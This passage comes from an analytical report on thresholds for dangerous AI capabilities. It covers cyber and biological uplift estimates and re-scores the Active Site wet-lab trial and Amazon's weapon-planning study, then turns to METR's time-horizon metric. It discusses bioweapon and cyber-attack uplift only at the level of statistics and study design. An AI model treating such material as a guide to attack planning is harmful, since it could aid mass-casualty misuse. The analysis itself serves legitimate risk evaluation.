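T is a risk threshold, a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. Companies mostly use capability thresholds instead. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

Proponents of risk thresholds make five arguments for them. A risk threshold concerns the harm that society cares about, while a capability may turn out to be harmless. It lets people compare dangers, since deaths from cyber attacks and from epidemics can be measured in the same unit. It links risk estimates to decisions, so that a company can't produce an estimate and ignore it. A company that sets the threshold in advance can't decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. Finally, a risk threshold leaves developers free to find better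 safeguards, because it limits the harm without prescribing how to prevent it.

They also discuss four objections:

- Nobody can estimate these risks reliably. There are few past incidents, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which know more about attackers.
- AI has so many uses that no developer can foresee or answer for all the consequences. Koessler and colleagues reply that a threshold can specify which harms count.
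- Companies would have a reason to produce low estimates. Outside assessors could make this harder, especially if different people estimate each stage of an attack.
- People disagree about how much risk is acceptable. But companies already answer that question, without saying so, whenever they release a model.

The first objection is the most serious, and Koessler and colleagues largely accept it. They conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions and capability thresholds, but should not determine them until the estimates improve. Raman and colleagues similarly warn that estimates for rare catastrophes may give a very broad range instead of a clear threshold.

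The third objection applies in reverse to an outsider, since a critic of a company could choose a high N or h to get a low threshold. An outsider can guard against this by publishing her inputs, preferably before she looks at the results.

Using a capability threshold still requires a judgement about acceptable harm, and Raman and colleagues note that such thresholds can contain a risk tolerance implicitly. A reader can sometimes calculate that tolerance with the formula T = (u* − 1) × N × P × h. Anthropic considered a ratio of 2.8 or less acceptable in its bioweapons-acquisition trial. If the trial's scores translated directly into successful attacks, that cut-off would imply a tolerance of 180 extra deaths a year in the invented scenario. Anthropic has not endorsed any such figure, but a critic could fairly ask what level of harm it considered acceptable.

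### A common threshold for cyber attacks

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues tried to derive common minimum thresholds from expected harm. They followed six steps from *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025): define attack scenarios, build a model of each, estimate the harm without AI, choose tests that indicate the relevant capability, estimate the uplift, and combine the results. For the fifth step, Murray and colleagues ask experts what each level of test performance implies for quantities such as P. The experts discuss the evidence, and each gives a best guess and a range.

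Anterola and colleagues had no such panel, so they chose most of the cyber figures themselves. They divided an estimated $500 billion of annual cybercrime damage among ten kinds of attack. For ransomware against large companies, they assumed 50,000 attempts a year, a 50% success rate and $4 million of harm per success, which makes $100 billion. They assumed that a publicly available model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add 5,000 attempts with a 60% success rate, causing another $12 billion of harm. Across all ten kinds of attack, the extra harm came to $67.9 billion a year.

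They call these figures illustrative, with good reason. The $500 billion could be anything from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and they adjusted the ten rows to add up to it. They also left out the help AI gives defenders.

The proposed cyber threshold is instead based on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. A model crosses it by completing the whole attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, within a fixed computing budget. No earlier model had done so. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, and Mythos Preview later succeeded in 6 of 10. Under this common threshold, both models would have triggered extra safeguards. OpenAI's own policy did require them for GPT-5.5, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold.

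The move from no completed attacks to some is a practical common minimum because it is easy to observe and harder to dispute than a chosen percentage. But Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't follow from the harm calculation. On their figures, a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion of harm a year, mostly by helping with simple crimes such as phishing. A government that tolerated only $1 billion of added harm, the benchmark they take from a California law, would have wanted restrictions well before April 2026. With $500 billion of existing harm, its u* would be 1.002.

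The rule also depends more on the number of attempts than it appears to. Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero so that one lucky run can't decide the verdict, but the Clopper–Pearson interval they use meets this requirement after a single success. A model with a true success rate of 5% would therefore cross the threshold 40% of the time in a test of 10 attempts and 92% of the time in a test of 50.

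Who can use the model matters at least as much as its score. Anterola and colleagues estimate that the model would cause $39.3 billion of extra harm with safety filters and $0.32 billion if the company admitted only vetted users. They had no source for the assumptions behind this difference, so they leave it for auditors to check. To keep the extra harm below $1 billion, the company would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what the public version allows.

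For models that speed up AI research, the paper proposes a threshold without estimating harm: progress at five times the usual rate for three months. It puts Anthropic's progress up to Mythos Preview at about 2.7 times the earlier trend. Anthropic's own threshold is a doubled rate over a full year. That adds as much extra progress as a fivefold rate for three months, so Anthropic's threshold is less strict than the lower multiple suggests.

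### Why biology has no number yet

Anterola and colleagues applied the same method to biological attacks and decided that the evidence couldn't support a threshold. Researchers can correct estimates of cybercrime with crime reports and insurance claims. In biology, however, N is close to zero for sophisticated modern attacks, nobody has observed P for the whole sequence of steps, and h is hypothetical. Experts can estimate all three, but they have no outcomes to check their estimates against.

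Anterola and colleagues found no test that meets three conditions: current models haven't mastered it, several organisations have validated it, and it covers every step from planning to release. Anthropic's uplift trials cover the most steps, but outsiders can't repeat them. One series gave uplift ratios of 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5, and Anthropic later judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. Without confidence intervals, readers can't tell whether these differences are more than noise.

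Most biological tests measure knowledge, while the main obstacles are obtaining materials, laboratory skill and delivery. The paper argues that large gains in knowledge may therefore do little to raise the chance of a successful attack. This is only partly right under its own model, in which P is the product of the probabilities of each stage. Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of producing a sound plan, then a 5% chance of completing the laboratory work and a 10% chance of releasing the virus effectively. P is 0.1%. If AI raises the chance of a sound plan to 80%, P rises to only 0.4%, but this fourfold increase would exceed a u* of 2.

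The argument is stronger if planning was already easy, because a probability of 80% can rise by only a quarter, to 100%. It is also stronger if people who need help with planning are more likely to fail in the laboratory, because that lowers the probabilities of success at later steps. Both conditions are plausible, but someone has to estimate how far each one holds. The paper adds that the physical obstacles may be shrinking as AI begins to control robots and guide people through laboratory work.

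Anterola and colleagues describe what a threshold might look like but don't set one. Experts would estimate the uplift at each stage, and a simulation would combine their estimates. A model would cross the threshold if the 90th percentile of the resulting ratio exceeded a figure such as 2 and the uplift was concentrated in the difficult stages. This means acting when there is more than a 10% chance that uplift exceeds 2. Someone with a u* of 2 would follow this rule if they considered a missed danger nine times as bad as needless safeguards.

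### From a trial result to the risk of an outbreak

Other researchers have used judgement to put numbers on biological risk. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, considered individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus. He estimated that if AI raised the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza from about 1% to 11%, and also helped them plan an attack, the annual probability of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Part of the increase comes from N, because he assumed that AI would double the share of capable graduates who try.

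Six experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) reviewed the work and gave similar estimates, with a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. But Righetti's 90% range for expected deaths without AI help is 146 to 35,000 a year, so for someone who would tolerate 100 extra deaths, u* could be anywhere from 1.7 to 1.003.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict the results of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. It also asked them for the probability that humans would cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe the survey in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

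The median answer was 0.3%. A quarter of the respondents said 0.005% or less, and a quarter said 1% or more. Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing that LLMs had not significantly helped the novices. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Parry and colleagues then asked about an imaginary repeat of the trial with newer models, in which 25% of the novices with LLMs succeeded, compared with 5% of those without. Given this fivefold uplift, respondents' median estimate of the risk of an outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. They evidently considered such a trial relevant, but expected the risk to rise much less than fivefold. One reason may be that the question included laboratory accidents, and helping novices would hardly affect the risk of those. The answers also don't isolate the models' effect, because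 a respondent who hears of a fivefold uplift may infer that AI has advanced in other dangerous ways too.

Such conditional answers may overstate how much people will raise their estimates when a milestone arrives. In an earlier survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if LLMs gained several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. By the time of the later survey, models already outscored most individual virologists on a test of this kind, yet the median estimate was still 0.3%. The two surveys had different respondents and questions, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

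### From a test score to real-world success

The formula for u* concerns attackers' real-world success, while a test measures success at a stand-in task. Converting one to the other is the weakest step in the calculation. Let k be the share of the measured uplift that carries over, so a trial ratio of r means a real ratio of 1 + k × (r − 1). If u* is 2 and k is 1, the scientist's cut-off in the trial is also 2. If only half the uplift carries over, the cut-off is 3, and if only a tenth does, it is 11. If the test understates the help that attackers get, k is above 1 and the cut-off falls below 2.

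The evidence gives little support to any single value of k. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with LLMs scored more than five times as high on written virology questions as those without. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, the group with LLMs did slightly worse than the group without, although nine successes in total are too few to rule out a doubling of the success rate. The median respondent to Parry and colleagues' survey had predicted that 27% of the LLM group would succeed, and the median virologist had predicted 40%, but only 5% did. Experts quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) attribute part of the difficulty of laboratory work to tacit knowledge, the skills people acquire only through practice.

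Cyber tests are closer to the real task, but the problem remains. Anterola and colleagues based their 60% success rate for attacks on large companies on Mythos Preview's 6 completions in 10 attempts. When they multiplied estimates for each stage of such an attack, they got 8.4%. Using that figure would lower their estimate of the extra harm from ransomware against large companies from $12 billion to about $1.7 billion. They report the discrepancy but don't resolve it.

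The survey by Parry and colleagues allows a rough calculation for biology. Their median respondent associated a fivefold uplift in the trial with 2.3 times the risk of an outbreak, which makes k about one third. The table uses that value for three respondents with different views of the current risk. It assumes that an outbreak kills exactly 100,000 people and that the scientist would tolerate 100 extra deaths a year.

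| Respondent's current risk estimate | Expected deaths per year | u* for the risk of an outbreak | Cut-off ratio in the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% (lower quartile) | 5 | 21 | 61 |
| 0.3% (median) | 300 | 1.33 | 2 |
| 1% (upper quartile) | 1,000 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

The cut-off in the first row is unreachable. If 5% of novices succeed without the model, the ratio can't exceed 20, so no result from this trial would lead someone with that view of the risk to restrict a model. A ratio of 2.5 would be enough for the other two respondents to justify restrictions. All three have the same tolerance for harm and differ only on how likely an outbreak is today.

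A company can dismiss the scientist's threshold of 2 as arbitrary if she publishes only that number. If she also publishes T, her estimate of the current risk and her value of k, the company has to explain which of them it rejects, and anyone else can substitute a different figure to see whether the verdict changes.

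## Re-scoring human uplift studies

Once the scientist at the health ministry has a threshold ratio and a view on which error is worse, she can try her method on data from two large studies. Hong and colleagues found no significant improvement from LLMs in their laboratory trial. In Amazon's study, Gupta and colleagues found material uplift in one of four weapon domains.

### The Active Site trial

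Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main laboratory methods. All got four hours of training in using LLMs. Hong and colleagues then randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and LLMs from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that ran without safety classifiers.

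Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received objectives but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Three core tasks modelled making a virus: keeping human cells alive and growing, assembling two rings of DNA, and producing a harmless virus in the cells. The other two tasks were pipetting accurately and measuring an amount of RNA. Staff tested each sample against a numerical standard without knowing which group it came from. The team had decided in advance to base its main conclusion on success at all three core tasks, which was the primary endpoint.

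| Outcome | Internet only (76 people) | With LLMs (77 people) | Ratio | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 |
| Cell culture (core) | 42 (55%) | 53 (69%) | 1.25 | 0.97–1.62 |
| DNA assembly (core) | 14 (18%) | 12 (16%) | 0.85 | 0.42–1.69 |
| Virus production (core) | 9 (12%) | 14 (18%) | 1.54 | 0.72–3.29 |
| Pipetting | 59 (78%) | 63 (82%) | 1.05 | 0.89–1.25 |
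| RNA measurement | 5 (7%) | 8 (10%) | 1.58 | 0.57–4.43 |

The paper gives the counts for the primary endpoint. Readers can calculate the counts for individual tasks from the published percentages, and these counts reproduce the published ratios.

### Why "no significant difference" is not "no uplift"

The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% without LLMs and 40.4% with them, but far fewer people succeeded, and small counts can hide a large effect. With 5 successes in the internet group, the LLM group would have needed 13, or 2.6 times the rate, to reach significance at the 5% level. If LLMs had doubled the success rate, the LLM group would have had about 10 successes, too few to reach significance. Hong and colleagues estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

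The estimate of 0.79 is also fragile, since two more successes in the LLM group would have raised it to 1.18. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* makes this point in its summary of the trial and concludes that the data are evidence against a large effect but don't settle whether there is a small one.

Whether the trial rules out dangerous uplift depends on how the scientist states her threshold. The difference in success rates was −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% range from −9.9 to 6.9. If she would act on a rise of 10 points, as in the invented test, she can be fairly confident that these models were below her threshold. If she would act on a doubling, she can't be as confident, because a doubling from 6.6% adds only 6.6 points, which is inside the range.

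### The probability that uplift exceeds a cut-off

After the trial, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that pools all five tasks and allows for differences in skill between participants. It puts the uplift for a "typical" task of this kind at 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. A credible interval is a range that contains the true value with the stated probability, if the model and its starting assumptions are right. (The range for the primary endpoint in the table also ends at 2.62, but that is a coincidence.)

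The scientist needs the probability that uplift exceeds her own cut-off, and she can approximate it from those three numbers. Uncertainty about a ratio is usually lopsided, with a longer tail above than below, so she treats its logarithm as normally distributed. The natural logarithms of 0.74 and 2.62 are −0.30 and 0.96, a distance of 1.26. A 95% interval of a normal distribution is 3.92 standard deviations wide, so the standard deviation is about 0.32. The logarithm of 1.42 is 0.35. For a cut-off u, then,

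P(uplift > u) = 1 − Φ((ln u − 0.35) / 0.32)

where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below the value in brackets. For a cut-off of 2, ln u is 0.69, which is a little over one standard deviation above 0.35, and about 14% of the distribution lies beyond it.

The true distribution need not have this shape. For a cut-off of 1, the approximation gives a probability of 86%, and the paper's model gives 85.5%. The interval isn't quite symmetrical around 1.42 on the logarithmic scale. If the scientist uses the interval's midpoint on that scale, 1.39, instead of 1.42, the probability for a cut-off of 2 falls from 14% to 13%.

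The table applies the rule for weighing errors to the company and the ministry. The company considers the two errors equally bad, while the ministry considers missing safeguards nine times as bad as the other error.

| Cut-off | Probability that uplift exceeds it | Company (acts above 50%) | Ministry (acts above 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | Adds safeguards | Adds safeguards |
| 1.5 | 43% | Doesn't | Adds safeguards |
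| 2 | 14% | Doesn't | Adds safeguards |
| 2.8 | 2% | Doesn't | Doesn't |

Readers who use a cut-off of 1.5 and readers who use 2 accept the same data and estimate but act on them differently. The last row uses the ratio Anthropic considered acceptable in its acquisition trial, although that trial compared scores on written plans, not success in a laboratory.

The ministry's verdict at a cut-off of 2 is less secure than the table suggests. The same statistical model also gives an estimate of 1.32 for the three core tasks together, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. On that estimate, the probability of a doubling is only 7% to 9%, depending on where one centres the distribution, and the ministry wouldn't act. This whole-sequence estimate is more relevant to someone worried about a novice who makes a virus from start to finish, while the estimate for a typical task suits someone who thinks real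 attackers would face other tasks of similar difficulty. At a cut-off of 1.5, the verdict is the same on either estimate, because the probability is still about 30% for the whole sequence.

An uplift of 1.42 on each of three tasks can't simply be multiplied to give 2.9 overall, because the tasks weren't independent. Multiplying the internet group's success rates for the three core tasks predicts that about one person would complete them all, but five did. The same people tended to succeed at several tasks, and nobody could attempt virus production without first succeeding at cell culture. Someone skilled enough to complete two of the tasks may also need less help with the third.

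These cut-offs also apply to uplift in the trial, not in real attacks. If only a third of the measured uplift carries over to real attacks, a reader who objects to a doubling there needs a cut-off of 4 in the trial. The probability that the trial uplift exceeds 4 is below 0.1%, so neither the company nor the ministry would act.

The same calculation gives a very different answer for the written biology tasks that Zhang and colleagues set, the longest of which allowed participants up to 13 hours. The study's odds ratio was 4.16, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. If about 5% of answers are right without LLMs, the probability that the ratio of success rates exceeds 2 is over 99%, and the probability that it exceeds 2.8 is almost 90%. Both readers would therefore act on that study. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) discusses the two studies together.

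### What the published material lets others change

Hong and colleagues published their pre-registration, statistical analysis plan and analysis code, with instructions for reproducing the analyses. Their data availability statement doesn't mention results for individual participants. The scientist can therefore change the cut-off for the whole trial, as above, but she would need each participant's results to make several other changes.

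The team lowered its standard for virus production after the trial, for example, from 100 billion copies of the viral genome per millilitre to 20 billion, because it had given participants too little DNA. It set the new figure to match what its own staff achieved. To re-score the trial under the original standard, a reader would need each participant's measured yield, which the published totals don't include.

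Another choice is whether to count people who dropped out. The main analysis includes the 25 participants who left early or missed too many sessions, of whom only four succeeded at cell culture. If they are excluded, 51 of 64 people with LLMs succeeded at cell culture, compared with 40 of 64 people without LLMs. The p-value falls from 0.059 to 0.025, which makes the result significant at the 5% level. It would not remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for the four single-task outcomes, but the team decided against that correction because each task reflects a distinct skill. Excluding people after randomisation could also bias the comparison, since those who stay may differ between the groups.

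The count of intermediate steps also depends on a cut-off. The LLM group led on 21 of 22 steps, one of which was getting the new gene into more than 5% of the cells. The pre-registered milestone for the same task was 25%, which 10 people in each group reached, so using that cut-off would reduce the count to 20 of 22. Active Site's summary gives 16 of 17 because it covers only the three core tasks and leaves out the five steps of the RNA task.

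### What a 2025 trial shows about 2026 models

The LLM group started with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. It got access to GPT-5 on 7 August and to Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. Re-scoring these results cannot show how much a model released in 2026 would have helped the same novices.

For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run such studies. One complained that readers confuse how well people perform with AI now with how well they would perform a few years after a launch, when they have become much better at using it. The trial measures current performance, but a company about to release a model needs to know about later performance too. The interviewees also worried about models changing during a study, as happened in this trial.

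Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, points out in a post for METR that such trials measure both what a model can do and how well participants use it, and that many participants may be slow to learn. In this trial, 40% of the LLM group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped the model diagnose it. This suggests that the trial understated the real effect. But people who used the LLMs more weren't significantly more successful at cell culture, and Righetti says nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate real effects.

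The baseline should stay useful for longer than the uplift result. Before the trial, experts disagreed widely about how many novices would succeed with the internet alone, and the median virologist expected 30%. The trial found that 6.6% did, and that figure doesn't depend on which LLMs exist, provided that later trials also block the AI summaries in search engines. If a 2026 trial finds that 20% of novices succeed with a new model, readers can compare that with a measured baseline instead of experts' estimates.

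Once the forecasters knew the results, Parry and colleagues asked them what a repeat of the study would show. The median forecast for the LLM group was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. If the baseline stayed the same, 11% would be about 1.7 times the baseline, still less than double. These forecasts deserve little weight, since the same forecasters had overestimated the 2025 result, and models have outpaced most people's short-term predictions on benchmarks.

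Only a new trial can settle the matter, and trials are slow and expensive. This one cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. While it ran, companies launched four new frontier models. Righetti therefore suggests holding trials about twice a year, to check the quicker benchmark tests that companies can run on every model. Between trials, a company might release a model that turns out to need stronger safeguards. He thinks this may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the company can still add those safeguards, which it can't once it has published the model's weights.

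Repeating the trial with novices also wouldn't show how much LLMs help more skilled attackers. In an online discussion inspired by the trial, *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, one commenter suggested recruiting doctoral students or researchers a few years past their doctorate. Righetti wants trials with experts too, but expects them to be much harder because experts are scarce and success at novel research is difficult to define. Outsiders may never see the results of some uplift studies. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, the researchers expect three to stay unpublished for commercial or security reasons.

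### Amazon's study of four weapon domains

In each weapon domain, Gupta and colleagues divided the participants into three groups. A crossover group wrote attack plans without the model on one day and revised them with the model on another. A control group wrote plans without the model, and a treatment group wrote them with it. The team measured "generative" uplift by comparing the treatment group's plans with all the plans written without the model. It measured "revisionist" uplift by comparing the crossover group's revised plans with its original ones.

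At least two technical experts and two specialists in terrorism or organised crime graded every plan. They scored each stage of the attack, then estimated how likely the whole plan was to deliver the weapon and to cause mass casualties, which in most scenarios meant at least 100.

Some of the improvement in the revisionist comparison may have come from extra time rather than from the model. The crossover group had four extra hours to revise its plans, and nobody revised a plan without the model, so no new analysis can separate the two effects. This is a good argument for Amazon's requirement that a gain appear in both comparisons.

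Material uplift is only one of the study's criteria. The table shows the results, with Amazon's cut-offs in brackets.

| Criterion | Chemical | Biological | Radiological | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material uplift | No | No | Yes | No |
| Expert-level instruction | 69% (10%) | 19% (10%) | 68% (10%) | 26% (10%) |
| Technical instruction | 97.8% (70%) | 96% (70%) | 96% (70%) | 97% (70%) |
| Likelihood of delivery | 11% (55%) | 7% (26%) | 23% (7%) | 8% (17%) |
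| Likelihood of mass casualties | 11% (3%) | 2.6% (4%) | 21% (2%) | – |

The technical instruction criterion hardly distinguishes between domains. A conversation meets it if a single answer contains both an instructional keyword, such as "procedure", and a scientific one, such as "gram". Almost anyone who plans an attack with a chatbot will get such an answer.

### Other cut-offs and fewer criteria

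All four domains exceed a 10% cut-off for expert-level instruction. All but the biological domain exceed a 25% cut-off, and only the chemical and radiological domains exceed 50%.

The verdicts at the 25% cut-off are much less reliable than those at 10% and 50%. If the percentages refer to plans, 26% in the nuclear domain is 24 plans out of 91, and two fewer would have put it below 25%. The 95% range is about 18% to 36% for the nuclear domain and about 12% to 28% for the biological domain, so both ranges include 25%.

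The number of criteria a reader requires matters more than this cut-off. The next table shows which domains reach the threshold under five rules.

| Criteria required | Expert cut-off 10% | Expert cut-off 25% | Expert cut-off 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (Amazon's rule) | Radiological | Radiological | Radiological |
| All except material uplift | Radiological | Radiological | Radiological |
| Both kinds of instruction, and mass casualties | Chemical, radiological | Chemical, radiological | Chemical, radiological |
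| Both kinds of instruction | All four | Chemical, radiological, nuclear | Chemical, radiological |
| Any one | All four | All four | All four |

The nuclear domain can't satisfy the rule in the third row, because its scenario ended with the delivery of smuggled material and had no casualties to estimate.

Counting a threshold as reached only when every criterion is met guards mainly against false alarms. If a dangerous model had an independent 80% chance of meeting each of four criteria, it would meet all four only 41% of the time. Real criteria overlap, so the true figure would be higher, but each added criterion still makes a "not reached" result more likely. A reader who thinks missed dangers are worse than false alarms has grounds for requiring fewer criteria.

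She should be careful about which criteria she drops, because material uplift is the only one that compares the model with a search engine. Without it, she might restrict a model for plans that people could have written anyway. She could still defend the fourth rule if she believes that expert-level teaching would help over several months, even though it didn't noticeably improve plans that people wrote in a day.

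The radiological verdict holds in every row, but it depends on each domain's cut-off for likelihood of delivery. Gupta and colleagues took these cut-offs from records of real plots. Terrorists used their weapon in 214 of 387 chemical plots, which gives a cut-off of 55%, but in only 3 of 42 radiological plots, which gives 7%. A chemical plan therefore needs a much higher likelihood of delivery than a radiological one to meet this criterion. If the cut-off were 10% for every domain, the chemical domain would meet the criterion too. At 25%, no domain would, and there would be no uplift in any domain under Amazon's own rule.

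The records contain no biological attack with 100 or more casualties, so the team used a threshold of 10. Of the 89 plots, 4 met it, a historical rate of 4%. With the threshold at 100, the historical rate would have been zero and the biological plans, at 2.6%, would have exceeded it, though they would still have failed on delivery.

The result also depends on whose ratings count. Amazon used the lower of two averages, one from technical experts and one from specialists in terrorism and crime. For biological plans, the technical experts put the likelihood of delivery at 7% and the specialists put it at 25%, just below the cut-off of 26%. The specialists' average for revised plans alone was 29%, so the biological domain would meet the criterion if the scientist used only their ratings and counted only revised plans. Amazon's choice of the lower average is easy to defend, though, because an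 attack fails if either the science or the secrecy fails.

### What needs the grades of individual plans

A figure in the paper shows the average gain on each measure for both kinds of uplift and marks which gains are significant. The scientist can use it to change the required gain from 10% of the scale to 5% or 20%, or to accept a gain in only one kind of uplift. This could matter in the chemical domain, where the revised plans' gains on some operational measures were almost large enough to count as material.

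For other changes she needs the grades of individual plans:

- To apply a different significance level or a milder correction for multiple tests, she needs the p-values or the grades behind them, because an asterisk shows only whether a result passed Amazon's test.
- To look for a few very dangerous plans, she needs the whole spread of grades. An average likelihood of 7% could mean that every plan had a 7% chance, or that most were hopeless and a few were excellent.
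- To count "near expert" instruction, which Amazon equates with the level of a doctoral student or teaching assistant, she needs the number of ratings at each of the four levels.
- To give less weight to lenient graders, she needs each expert's marks. Amazon averaged them, and called in another expert when two differed by at least 3 points on the 11-point scales or 30 percentage points on the likelihoods.

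A reader with a stricter cut-off can apply it to the earlier version of the model, but not to the released one. Amazon changed the model after these tests, and Gupta and colleagues report, without figures, that the new version no longer exceeded the thresholds.

### Apparent inconsistencies in the paper

Several numbers in the paper don't seem to agree, and the scientist should work out which of them could affect her verdict.

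The group sizes add up to 531, but the stated total is 527. Four people may have taken part in two domains, or the team may have excluded four plans at a late stage. A list of anonymous participant codes would show which happened. The discrepancy is under 1%, so it would hardly change the averages, but it could matter for a result as close as the nuclear domain's 26%.

The paper lists 46 technical and 32 operational experts, which makes 78, but gives the total as 67. Counting some experts twice may well explain the difference, because the 11 radiological and 11 nuclear experts were largely the same people. If all 11 were the same, counting them once gives exactly 67.

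A note under the results table almost certainly contains a misprint. It gives 70% as the cut-off for the reliability of the plans, which covers delivery and mass casualties, but the text applies the 70% to technical instruction and gives separate cut-offs for reliability. The ticks and crosses in the table agree with the text. If the note were correct, the main finding would be reversed, because the radiological plans reached only 23% and 21% on reliability.

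The description of the radiological result is harder to resolve. Material uplift requires both kinds of gain, but the text mentions only a significant generative gain, and the appendix recommends investigating only that gain. The verdict of material uplift is correct under Amazon's rule if at least one measure also improved significantly, and by a large enough amount, when people revised their plans. The figure should show whether any measure did, and an outsider could confirm it with the grades of individual plans.

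### Cut-offs chosen after the results

Anyone who re-scores a published study already knows the results, so she can choose a cut-off that gives the verdict she wants. In Amazon's study, a critic who wants the nuclear domain to count as dangerous can set the cut-off for expert-level instruction at 25%, while a defender of the company can set it at 30% to avoid that result. Both are round numbers, and either sounds reasonable on its own.

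Re-scorers have the same freedom when they choose an outcome. One person could accurately report that LLMs significantly improved cell culture among those who stayed to the end of the Active Site trial, and another that fewer people completed the core tasks with LLMs than without. But suppose a model makes no difference and a critic tries four outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If she reports whichever looks worst, her chance of raising a false alarm can be as high as 20%.

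Changing the scoring or analysis after a trial isn't always suspect. Hong and colleagues lowered their standard for virus production after the trial, but before anyone in charge of the analysis knew which participants had used LLMs. They also replaced their planned statistical test because it works badly with as few successes as the trial had. They couldn't have known which group either change would favour. Third parties can't be blinded to results that are already published, but they can publish their threshold now and apply it to the next study.

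For a study that is already out, she can report the verdict for a range of cut-offs, or simply state where it changes.

| Result | Reader | The verdict changes at a cut-off of |
|---|---|---|
| Active Site, typical task | Acts above 50% | 1.42 |
| Active Site, typical task | Acts above 10% | about 2.15 |
| Active Site, core tasks together | Acts above 10% | about 1.9 |
| Amazon, expert-level instruction | Any | 19% (biological), 26% (nuclear), 68% (radiological), 69% (chemical) |

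A reader would consider the threshold reached if their cut-off is below the figure in the last column. They don't have to trust the scientist's own choice of cut-off, and she gains nothing by adjusting it slightly. The table also shows which disagreements about the cut-off would change the verdict. For example, cut-offs of 30% and 60% for expert-level instruction lead to the same verdict in all four domains.

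A range of cut-offs can also mislead if the re-scorer shows only the part that suits her. It should include the company's own cut-off and extend in both directions until the verdict changes or further cut-offs become implausible. She should also re-score each outcome that a reasonable person might have chosen. The two Active Site estimates in the table, for example, give opposite verdicts for a ministry that has a cut-off of 2 and acts above 10%. The ministry should describe that result as borderline.

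## Re-scoring tests of AI agents

A test of an AI agent usually leaves a fuller record than a novice's attempt to grow a virus, because the transcript logs every message the agent wrote, every command it ran and every reply it got. Anyone who has the transcript can grade the run again by different criteria, such as how far the agent got, whether it followed the rules, or whether a faulty tool stopped it. Evaluators also usually run an agent several times on each task, so outsiders can choose how often it must succeed. Transcripts can also reveal weak elicitation, but not what the agent would have done with better tools.

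### METR's time horizon

METR sums up an agent's ability in one number, the time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent succeeds with a given probability. METR expects an agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours to succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. The agent usually works several times faster than the expert.

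The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program marks each run as a pass or a fail. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the same tasks and averages their successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it mostly relies on expert estimates. It then fits a logistic curve, which falls from near 100% success on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones:

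p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. Solving for t gives the horizon for any other success rate:

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

On the original suite of 170 tasks, METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 289 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. These two points give a β of about 0.58, which we can use in the formula to calculate the other rows of the table.

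| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 h 49 min (METR) |
| 60% | 2 h 24 min |
| 70% | 1 h 8 min |
| 80% | 27 min (METR) |
| 90% | 7 min |
| 95% | 2 min |

If the scientist's cut-off is a one-hour task, Opus 4.5 has reached it at a required success rate of 70% but not at 80%. She shouldn't use rows much further down the table. For 99%, the formula gives about seven seconds, but METR declines to report that horizon because measuring it would need many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result.

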